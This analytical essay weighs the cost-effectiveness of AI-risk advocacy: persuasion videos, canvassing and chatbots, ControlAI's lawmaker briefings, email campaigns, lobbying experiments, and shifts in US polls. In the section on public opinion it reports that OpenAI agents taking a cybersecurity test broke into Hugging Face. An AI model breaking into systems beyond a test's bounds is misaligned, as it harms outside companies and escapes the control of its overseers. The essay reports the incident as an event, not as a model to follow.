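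Payment also gives opponents something to attack. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, said the money going to the opposing camps has polarized the field and weakened policy. If she is right, sponsored videos may contribute to these problems, which their budgets don't account for.

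### A minute in a hall and a minute on a phone

Mox, a community space in San Francisco, advertised a three-month fellowship for twenty video creators by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 viewer minutes. At the Harvard book event, about 180 people sat through 61 minutes, or about 10,980 minutes in total. A campaigner who treated Mox's figure as a price for attention in general would value that at about $92, the cost of the same amount of video viewing.

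Hiring a hall and bringing in a speaker costs more than $92, so nearly every public lecture is poor value by this measure. If such an evening costs $3,000, the same money would buy 360,000 minutes of video, and the lecture would be the better purchase only if a minute in the hall had as much effect as 33 minutes on a screen. It might, since the audience could ask questions and had set aside the evening, but it might also have less effect, since nearly everyone at Harvard took the risk seriously before the talk began. Neither total measures how many people changed their minds.

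### The cost of a change that lasts

A fairer comparison would divide the cost by the number of people who changed their minds and stayed changed:

cost per lasting change = cost / (people reached × persuasion effect × persistence).

If a $1,000 campaign reaches 500 people and changes the opinions of 4% who would not have changed them otherwise, and a quarter of those changes remain months later, it has produced 500 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 5 lasting changes at $200 each.

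A persuasion rate measured in a survey should be applied only to people who read the material as the participants did. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, says its articles have lastingly convinced about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. His group gave articles and videos to survey participants, found that an average of 22% changed their minds and kept their new view, and applied such rates to readership estimates based mostly on circulation figures. He acknowledged that those estimates may be too high. Survey participants have a reason to read the article in front of them, while many newspaper buyers skip it. If only one in ten of the supposed readers had read the articles as the participants did, the total would be 180,000.

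### Chatbots against advertisements

The fullest attempt to estimate the cost of persuasion concerns immigration policy, not AI risk. Chen and colleagues, including Joshua Kalla, who worked on the deep canvassing experiments, tested whether a chatbot could win support for letting unauthorized immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In a survey experiment, a conversation with the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about five points of each increase remained.

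The researchers then estimated what it would cost to get voters to watch an advertisement or talk to the chatbot outside a survey. For advertising, they used campaign professionals' price of $50 per 1,000 showings, or five cents each. For the chatbot, they spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to it, and got 55 conversations. A second round offered $1 for a conversation and brought in 102 people for about $264. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

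| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75, for the version later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*.

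The advertisement looks expensive because the researchers cut its effect to 1% of what they had measured, while leaving the chatbot's effect unchanged. They had asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would remain outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest because real campaigns usually have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

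With the median answer, the lasting effect of an advertisement is 0.7 points and each persuaded person costs about $7, far less than with any of the chatbot methods. If the chatbot's effect also shrinks to 14% of its original size, its cost per persuaded person rises to between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may favor the chatbot, since people on Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people who came through Meta. They also counted a single typed statement as a conversation. In the paid round, 73 of the 102 users typed a second statement, and counting only those users raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

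Newer chatbots are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that four models raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. If that advantage lasted, the $48 would fall to about $32. Replacing 1% with 14% cuts the advertisement's cost to a fourteenth, so the choice of discount matters much more than the improvement in the models.

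A chatbot might also take over deep canvassing, the most labour-intensive kind of persuasion. *Deep canvassing using AI* reports an experiment in which 1,111 Americans talked to an AI about immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversation raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15 standard deviations immediately afterwards. This is about twice the effect of human canvassers, though the human effect lasted for months.

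The limit is still finding willing people. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, fewer than 1% typed two or more statements. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people, even with no discount. Campaigners against AI risk have an additional problem because people who distrust AI may stay away, as with AI-moderated panels.

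### An hour of canvassing and a video budget

Nobody has measured every input for AI risk, but low and high guesses can show which ones matter. The canvassing figures come from the New York volunteer in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, whose numbers were similar to those of other volunteers on the campaign. The table uses four to eight conversations an hour and treats the volunteer's guess of a 15% effect as a high estimate. The $30 value for an hour is invented. The video figures use the cost of AI in Context's first video. The low case assumes 30,000 views, in the middle of the range the team had expected, and the high case uses the 8.9 million it received. The effects on viewers are guesses.

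| | Canvassing, low | Canvassing, high | Video, low | Video, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30 | $30 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| People reached | 4 | 8 | 30,000 | 8.9 million |
| Persuasion effect, in points | 1 | 15 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Lasting changes | 0.002 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 44,500 |
| Cost per lasting change | $15,000 | $50 | About $107,000 | $3.60 |

Canvassing is cheaper if all the guesses are low, and the video is cheaper if they are all high. Changing only the number of views can reverse either ranking. If the other guesses are high but the video gets only 30,000 views, a lasting change costs about $1,070 through the video, compared with $50 through canvassing. If the other guesses are low but the video gets 8.9 million views, a lasting change costs $360 through the video, compared with $15,000 through canvassing.

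A funder can't count on a video getting 8.9 million views. If one video in ten gets that many and the other nine get 30,000 each, the average cost under the high assumptions is about $35, still less than canvassing. If only one in twenty does, the average is about $68. AI in Context has had two successes in two attempts, but teams whose videos fail are less likely to publish their figures.

The effect on each viewer can also reverse the ranking. With 8.9 million views and the other high assumptions, the video remains cheaper than canvassing if it changes the minds of more than about seven viewers in 10,000. Campaigns move so few votes in general elections that a campaigner can't assume even that rate, though it seems low for a video that people watch for about ten minutes on average.

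People who hear about AI risk from a canvasser may talk about it more than people who see a video, and the formula doesn't account for this. In the chain model, raising R from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly doubles a campaign's total. That could change which channel does better when the two are close, but not when the video reaches 300 times as many people.

Hours and dollars are also hard to exchange. A volunteer with a free Saturday can knock on doors, but she can't use those hours to help fund a professional video. She can also reach only so many people; there were usually more willing voters than the New York canvasser could talk to. Under the high assumptions, matching the video would take about 74,000 hours of canvassing. Canvassers can work in one congressional district, though, while a video's viewers may live in dozens of countries, so most of those 8.9 million views may do nothing to influence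 a particular legislator.

Ordinary polling can't show whether a video changes seven minds in 10,000. Detecting an effect that small on a yes-or-no question would take roughly eight million people in each of two groups. Effects on actions are easier to detect, because hardly anyone emails a legislator about AI in an ordinary week. ControlAI could put a different link on each leaflet, video and lecture slide and count the emails sent through each link. It could then divide each count by the money and volunteer time spent, and ask the senders six months later whether they had done anything else.

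## What moves lawmakers: meetings, messages and protests

The House of Commons has 650 members and the US Congress has 535, so a few advocates can try to meet them all. It is hard to tell whether a lawmaker who listened politely has changed position, and whether the advocate caused the change.

### How ControlAI's briefings worked

ControlAI had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it began approaching lawmakers in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), a ControlAI policy adviser, describes how she got meetings. She started with lawmakers who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with. When they didn't answer, she wrote again, because an overloaded office tends to deal with whatever is at the top of its inbox. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked her. At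 the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested.

By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers from the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Each briefing lasted about 45 minutes. She estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems, so offices rarely had anyone who could study the subject.

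García Martínez opened by handing over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement and letting the lawmaker read the signatories' names. If she had opened with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, she would have had to prove it. The names gave credibility to a campaigner the lawmaker had never met.

Some lawmakers suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She answered that scientists with less to gain had given the same warning, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One lawmaker was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for!" A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes.

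ControlAI then asked the lawmaker to support a public statement that mentioned extinction. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had supported it, and in its report on 2025 ControlAI put the figure at about one in two.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. If a third of the first 70 led to support and half of all 140 did, about two-thirds of the second 70 did. That overstates the improvement if some of the early group took months to decide. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win because no colleagues had joined them yet. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, and lawmakers found it easier to join people they trusted, a pattern that resembles complex contagion.

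She also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The number of signatures doesn't show this.

| Date | Supporters | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 (a third of those briefed) | 4, counting from December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

Growth in signatures sped up in the second half of 2025 and then slowed. The most willing lawmakers may have signed by then. ControlAI had also started asking its supporters to call for a ban on superintelligence, which left less time for collecting signatures.

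### What a signature is worth

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but does not ask for a ban. A lawmaker who privately thinks extinction is far-fetched could still sign because the government ought to keep its promises.

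In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers made a harder request, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Checking how many of these lawmakers had signed the earlier statement would test Alfour's hope that easy public steps lead to harder ones.

In 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted the most detailed outside evaluation of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. It isn't fully independent. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. They compared the campaign with eight others in the UK and concluded that its speed was at or near the top, even though it had only about three full-time advisers and an unfamiliar issue.

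The campaign looks less unusual if only MPs are counted. Ninety-three of the 125 signatories sat in the UK Parliament, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
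| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

The other campaigns had advantages. Most British voters already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. MPs also only had to sign a parliamentary motion to support the Big Ask, which commits them to little. The evaluation covered well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so matching Zero Hour's pace from scratch is still impressive. But MPs have a power to pass or block laws that members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures don't, and 46 MPs are about 7% of the Commons.

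Success rates also leave out everyone who never agreed to a meeting, and those people are probably harder to convince than people who make time for a stranger's talk on AI. If ControlAI wrote to 500 lawmakers (an invented figure) and half of the 150 who met it signed, then only 15% of those it approached would have signed. A funder who wants to know how many more lawmakers ControlAI can persuade needs the real number it approached.

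Some supporters signed without a briefing. The evaluation reports more than 160 meetings and a success rate of 48.5%, which suggests that around 80 supporters came from meetings. The other 45 or so must mostly have signed by email or before their meeting started. A colleague may have told them about the campaign, or they may already have been worried.

García Martínez acknowledges that events helped. Sexualized deepfakes made lawmakers doubt existing laws, and AI became more visible in everyday life. To estimate how much would have happened anyway, someone could count how often members mentioned superintelligence in a similar parliament that ControlAI had not approached.

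ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, while companies met ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This gap suggests why a hundred signatures might leave government policy unchanged. But ministers meet companies as part of their job, so the count doesn't prove the companies got their way.

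### Meetings in Washington

The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional staff in the two years before it closed in 2025 for lack of money. It wanted the government to license the most powerful AI systems, and also proposed smaller measures such as whistleblower protection. It reported that talk of pausing AI development met blank stares. Its director, who thought the field had too few advocates, estimated that an average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, no more than a single half-hour meeting would take.

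Congressional offices accepted the group's edits to three draft bills, including some that gave a safety office more power. Three offices quoted its endorsements in their press releases. A former staff member later thought that nobody really knew how much difference the work had made. The group had also hired too quickly, so its closure is weak evidence about whether meetings work.

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes an earlier effort by Orpheus, who was working with the Center for AI Safety. Orpheus sent a mass email to technology policy staffers and held 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. Many staffers were worried about extinction, which Orpheus had expected them to dismiss as science fiction. They were glad that someone else was working on it but had no plans to do so themselves. About one office in ten was considering a leading role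 in legislation. Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill.

ControlAI started its own US briefings in mid-2025. According to lgonza, it met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees. Miotti, who founded the group, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it has shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. Orpheus had regretted arriving without a draft bill, because staffers kept asking for one.

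About half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed in Britain signed something, while the earlier American meetings produced a few allies and some edited bills. Part of the reason is that the American meetings were mostly with staff, who can write memos but can't sign a public statement on a senator's behalf. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with lawmakers. The British request was also easier to grant, because it asked the government to keep a promise, while the American one asked Congress for a new licensing system.

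Alfour would say that advocates fail when they avoid the subject of extinction. Orpheus did usually mention loss of control as one of several dangers, and would emphasize it more if starting again. But the Center for AI Policy spoke frankly about catastrophe and still didn't win the laws it wanted.

Timing probably mattered too. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing where members showed an awareness of the subject "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". The hearing took place in mid-2025, around the time the Center for AI Policy closed. The center's 406 meetings may have helped produce that awareness, and so may the release of better AI models. Either way, an advocate who returned a year later with the same arguments would have found a more receptive audience.

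Lawmakers also hear from people who disagree. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a private session where the founder of a technology think tank told members of Congress, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund safety research.

### Messages sent through a website

ControlAI's website helps people write to their representatives, either in their own words or with a prepared letter. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the US and UK had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages, about five each. ControlAI now reports a total of more than 195,000 messages on its page about its US work.

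The best evidence on what the emails achieved comes from Britain. People there sent over 10,000, and lgonza credits these with about five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A prepared letter takes about two minutes to send, so each signature took 33 to 67 hours of volunteers' time. Three advisers working full-time for 16 months spent about 60 hours on each of the 125 signatures. By this rough measure, the two methods took about the same time per signature, although the estimate for emails is uncertain and leaves out the time spent building the tool and the mailing list.

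Messages and meetings may also reinforce each other. García Martínez says that constituents' emails made the issue more pressing for MPs while she was trying to meet them. An MP who has had twelve emails about superintelligence has a reason to accept a briefing on it. If the MP then signed, the signature would be counted in the evaluation as a result of the briefing.

Emails have more competition in Washington. *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis of letter-writing campaigns, estimates that a congressional office now receives perhaps 3,000 contacts a week. If all 160,000 of ControlAI's messages had gone to Congress in one year, each office would have received about 300, or roughly one in every 500 contacts. Websites also make messages so easy to send that legislators can no longer infer much from a large number of them about how strongly people feel.

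A Congressional Management Foundation survey asked senior staff in Congress what influences an undecided member. Staff gave the most weight to in-person visits, followed by individual messages from constituents, then lobbyists, then form messages. Most said that even form messages had some influence. These answers may not be entirely candid, since staff have an incentive to say that voters matter more than lobbyists. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists said the opposite, but they also have an incentive to say so.

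### Experiments in legislatures

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive a message and then looking at how they vote. None of the experiments described here concerned AI.

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher, worked with coalitions that were already running campaigns. One coalition had citizens email New Hampshire legislators in support of smoke-free workplace bills (MSUToday, 2023). *Writing Your Representatives* reports that legislators received an average of three emails and that support rose by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, Bergan and Rick Cole had constituents telephone legislators about another bill, and support rose by about 12 points. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) says the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender or on how competitive the district was.

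The Michigan legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and those who got 65 were no more likely to support the bill than the others. The study was too small to detect modest differences, but it suggests that most of the effect comes from the first couple of dozen calls. If so, a campaign with 6,500 willing callers might do better to divide them among a hundred legislators than to have them all call one.

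These effects would probably be smaller in a national legislature. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails there are proportionally equivalent to hundreds in a US House district. *Writing Your Representatives* adjusts for population and the extra attention that Congress gets, and assumes a smaller effect than Bergan found. It estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The median cost, including the value of volunteers' time, is $440,000 in Michigan and $58 million in Congress.

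The same model gives 160,000 messages roughly an 8% chance of changing one vote in Congress. This estimate assumes that people write personal messages about a particular bill. When the analysis appeared, ControlAI's prepared letter instead expressed general concern about existential risk, which a legislator could share without changing any vote.

Professional advocates have done less well in experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The first is closest to what ControlAI does. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans met legislators in their offices and explained bills that would help veterans. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers chose at random who met whom and which four of the 16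 bills they discussed, then counted how many bills each legislator co-sponsored.

| Who explained the bill | Bills co-sponsored | Difference from no briefing, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | |
| The veteran | 13.5% | −1.2 points |
| The staff member | 26.7% | +4.0 points |

The adjustment matters because two bills that were already popular came up more often in the staff member's meetings. After it, the staff member's effect has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it could be zero. Camp and colleagues still conclude that legislators trust neutral staff more than outside advocates, which is more believable because an experiment with the same staff member a year earlier found an increase of about five points. The result for the veteran is clearer. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, knew his subject and had good relationships in the building,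 but didn't gain co-sponsors.

The other three experiments tested whether emailing research to legislators, and in one case also sending a copy by post, made them more likely to tweet support for higher education spending when asked. Very few tweeted, whether or not they had received the research, and nobody did in the last experiment. With so few tweets, the experiments could have missed a small effect. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a paper on Congress, also estimates that lobbying has only a modest effect on votes.

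These results give advocates reason to doubt that explaining the facts will persuade lawmakers, but briefings about superintelligence may work differently. Legislators already had views on veterans, and the bills were well under way. Most of the lawmakers García Martínez met had barely heard of the danger, and information can have more effect on someone who has none. She also asked for support on the spot, when refusing would have been awkward, which could explain a high rate of signatures even if the arguments changed few minds.

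Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments that help separate the effect of the setting from that of the messenger. In one, Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbyists could change a legislator's public position by taking the legislator's staffer to dinner, but not by talking to the staffer in the capitol building. Both conversations were in person, so physical presence can't explain the difference. People may listen better when they aren't at work, or feel that they owe something to whoever paid for the meal. García Martínez learned a similar lesson when an MP offered to fetch coffee. She declined because the meeting was running late. Her colleague accepted, and later told her that people who rush through their talking points seem to want only a signature.

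In the other experiment, Yan (2020) compared phone calls to state legislators from an interest group's employee with calls from constituents. The employee's calls had no effect on the legislators, but there was some evidence that the constituents' calls influenced them. Both groups phoned, which suggests that who contacts a legislator matters more than whether they call, write or visit.

Money affects who gets a meeting. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, an organization requested meetings for its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. Scholars Strategy Network reports that offices were more willing to meet with members presented as donors than with those presented as ordinary constituents, even though none was a well-known donor. A campaign against AI risk whose supporters include donors could use this advantage, but so can the AI industry, which has far more money.

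ControlAI held some of its UK briefings online and others in person, so it could compare the two formats directly by publishing the share of lawmakers who signed after each. A fair test would assign the format at random, because lawmakers who ask for a video call may be busier or less interested than those who offer to meet in person.

### Constituents who travel to Washington

A lobbying day brings voters into their representatives' offices, the kind of contact that congressional staff say they value most. PauseAI US, the legally separate American branch of the protest movement, organized one in 2026 as part of a conference called PauseCon. It arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people, including volunteers from Idaho and Alaska.

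The organizers first trained the volunteers, telling them to be polite, obey the law and state their real worries plainly. Each volunteer was to ask the member of Congress to support a global treaty halting development of the most advanced AI, and to speak publicly about extinction risk. As a fallback, volunteers could ask for support for an existing bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would require the government to evaluate advanced AI.

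Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told them that a staffer had asked whether he was one of the "idiots" who wanted China to win. Leahy agreed that a pause by America alone would be foolish and said he wanted an international deal like those of the Cold War. The staffer reportedly said "huh". This was a small success, but it suggests that earlier talk of a pause may have met blank stares partly because staffers thought the United States would stop while China carried on.

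One participant, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attended several meetings and found them hard to judge because staffers are polite to everyone. The staff asked good questions. A member of Congress had planned to attend one meeting, but a vote delayed him or her and left time only to say hello. Another organizer wrote to his representative's office for weeks until it changed its mind. As with ControlAI's follow-ups, persistence seems to have mattered more than a single visit, though people are less likely to talk about the offices that never replied.

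The volunteers also held a protest in front of the Capitol. A few passers-by stopped to talk, but the participant noticed little other attention and suspected that people in Washington see too many protests to care. The participant thought the protest mainly benefited the protesters, who came away feeling part of a group. If that feeling brings more of them back to congressional offices, a protest could influence lawmakers who never saw it. PauseAI US could check this by recording whether volunteers who protested later arranged more meetings than those who didn't.

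### What members of Congress say in public

Most of these efforts aim to get lawmakers to speak up, so lawmakers' public statements are one way to measure progress. *What Washington Says About AGI*, published on LessWrong in January 2026, used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. It also compared these scores with a measure of each member's ideology. One full run cost about $300.

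Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members. The writer judged that about 20 took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties. The members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats, but there were so few of them that this could be chance.

Taking AGI seriously doesn't always lead to caution. The post lists 21 members and describes seven of them as mostly or only concerned with winning a race against China. One of the seven, Bruce Westerman, a Republican from Arkansas, said humankind might have been better off without AI, but "the cat's out of the bag". Closing the awareness gap that ControlAI describes may therefore not be enough, because a lawmaker who learns that superintelligence is possible may decide that America should build it first. An advocate also has to persuade him that it would be dangerous even if America built it.

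Three of the members most concerned about safety had a technical background, so they may have needed less persuading than most. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's degree in machine learning.

The method is rough, and the writer describes the scores as noisy. The writer checked many of the quotations against their sources and found at least one minor mistake. Some judgments rest on very little evidence, such as a podcast that one member recorded with Yudkowsky in 2023. Members who have said nothing may be worried in private, and those who speak may be saying what their voters want to hear.

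A journalist who sorted members by hand found a much clearer political divide. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* covers 256 members and classes nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. The journalist asked every member to check their category. Several Democrats' staff objected to the word "critical", and about a dozen of their members ended up as "mixed". The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because members can agree that AGI is coming and disagree about whether to regulate chatbots or data centres. An advocate's briefing about superintelligence may therefore get a fair hearing from both parties, while a bill to regulate AI companies divides them.

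The same analysis could show whether lobbying works. Someone could repeat it every few months, note when each member first spoke about losing control of AI, and compare that date with the date of the member's first briefing. They would also have to account for the news. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September 2026, lawmakers across the political spectrum were floating AI proposals amid concern over recent cyberattacks. If unbriefed members began speaking out as quickly as briefed ones, the attacks would be the likelier cause.

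## Whether persuasion has become political change

Americans grew more worried about AI between 2025 and 2026, lawmakers in several countries began discussing superintelligence, and dozens of US candidates won elections after campaigning against technology companies. AI risk campaigners had been working for results like these, but other events in the same period could have changed minds and votes even without their briefings and videos. AI agents broke into a real company, more people started using AI, and residents fought plans for data centres near their homes.

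### Opinion from April 2025 to November 2026

Quinnipiac University has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). In late September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls little changed. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance could easily explain the small fall in September, but not the earlier rise of 11 points.

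Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports on a Bentley University and Gallup poll that asked a similar question. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The two polls found different shares of people who expect harm, probably because their questions were worded differently, but both show an increase.

Wording matters even more in questions about extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be concerned about it without considering the risk high.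 In an early March Fox News poll, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. A campaigner who presented 52% in March and 73% in September as a trend would be comparing answers to different questions.

People who worry about AI don't necessarily want the same remedy. Quinnipiac found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

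Salience is harder to measure than concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Denise, the pharmacist, could be one of them and still talk to candidates only about drug prices. A voter who does care about AI also needs to see a difference between the candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in which few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

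The November midterms gave a better measure for data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. More than half called data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. At least one AI issue had therefore become more salient to voters, but it concerned land, water and electricity.

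### Whether the Hugging Face attack changed opinion

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its incident report. On Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life, worry did not rise between the March and September polls, although a rise would be expected if frightening incidents drive opinion.

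Quinnipiac's question may have missed part of the effect, which a question about society might have picked up. An attack on a technology company can make people more worried about AI's effect on society without changing what they expect from the chatbot that helps with their emails. In the October ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but only 49% said it was bad for them personally.

Other polls give some evidence of such a change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September survey. In an NBC News poll taken before the attack, 57% of registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But the two NBC polls used different questions, and the first surveyed registered voters while the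 second surveyed people who had voted.

In September, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. If the attack did increase worry, it did not make autonomous agents people's main fear.

Measuring the attack's effect properly would require asking the same questions shortly before and after it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that came close, asking the same core questions in February–March and June–July. But its second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI concluded that its agents were responsible. Polls several months apart can also miss a jump in worry that fades within weeks, as most persuasion effects do.

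The large rise before March needs a different explanation, since the attack hadn't happened yet. Other answers in the Quinnipiac polls suggest that concern about work was a major reason for it.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will probably reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| AI could make my own job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% |
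| I use AI to research topics | 37% | 51% |

People became more worried about jobs while also using AI more. They might have seen what it could do, read about layoffs, or heard their employer's plans. The table doesn't show which of these raised their worry, but any of them could have done so without a campaign about extinction.

Campaign videos alone could hardly have produced the change. Eleven percentage points of American adults is about 29 million people. The first AI in Context video, an unusual success, had 8.9 million views. If each view had come from a different American adult and the video had persuaded one viewer in a hundred, it would have persuaded 89,000 people. The campaign would have needed about 320 such videos to persuade 29 million. Advocates may have had more influence indirectly, by supplying journalists with arguments and experts to quote, but a poll can't show whether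 they did.

### What rain can show about rallies

To show that campaigning caused a political change, a researcher needs something unrelated to politics that made campaigns stronger in some places than in others. The best example, from outside AI, is *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), in which Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. The Tea Party held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due.

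Rain kept people at home, so the researchers compared places where it rained on the day of the rallies with places where rain had been about equally likely but didn't fall. On average, these places should have had similar politics, so any later difference between them probably came from the size of the rallies. Simply comparing places with large and small rallies would be misleading, because conservative areas probably had larger rallies and would have voted Republican anyway.

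Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the effect of each extra protester:

votes per extra protester = (votes in dry places − votes in rainy places) / (protesters in dry places − protesters in rainy places).

The researchers found that each extra protester added well over one Republican vote in the 2010 midterms. As an invented example, if dry places averaged 300 protesters and rainy places 200, and Republicans later won 700 more votes in the average dry place than in the average rainy one, each extra protester would have added seven votes. The local movement was also stronger where it had stayed dry, and members of Congress whose districts had large protests voted more conservatively.

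The method assumes that rain on one day in 2009 could affect votes in 2010 only through the rallies. That is plausible, because few people remember the weather for 18 months. The result is good evidence that gathering in person can influence people who were not there. The study did not test online campaigns, so it doesn't show that rallies work better. The method also relies on comparing many rallies held on the same day, as the Tea Party's were, so it can't measure the effect of a single protest outside Anthropic's office.

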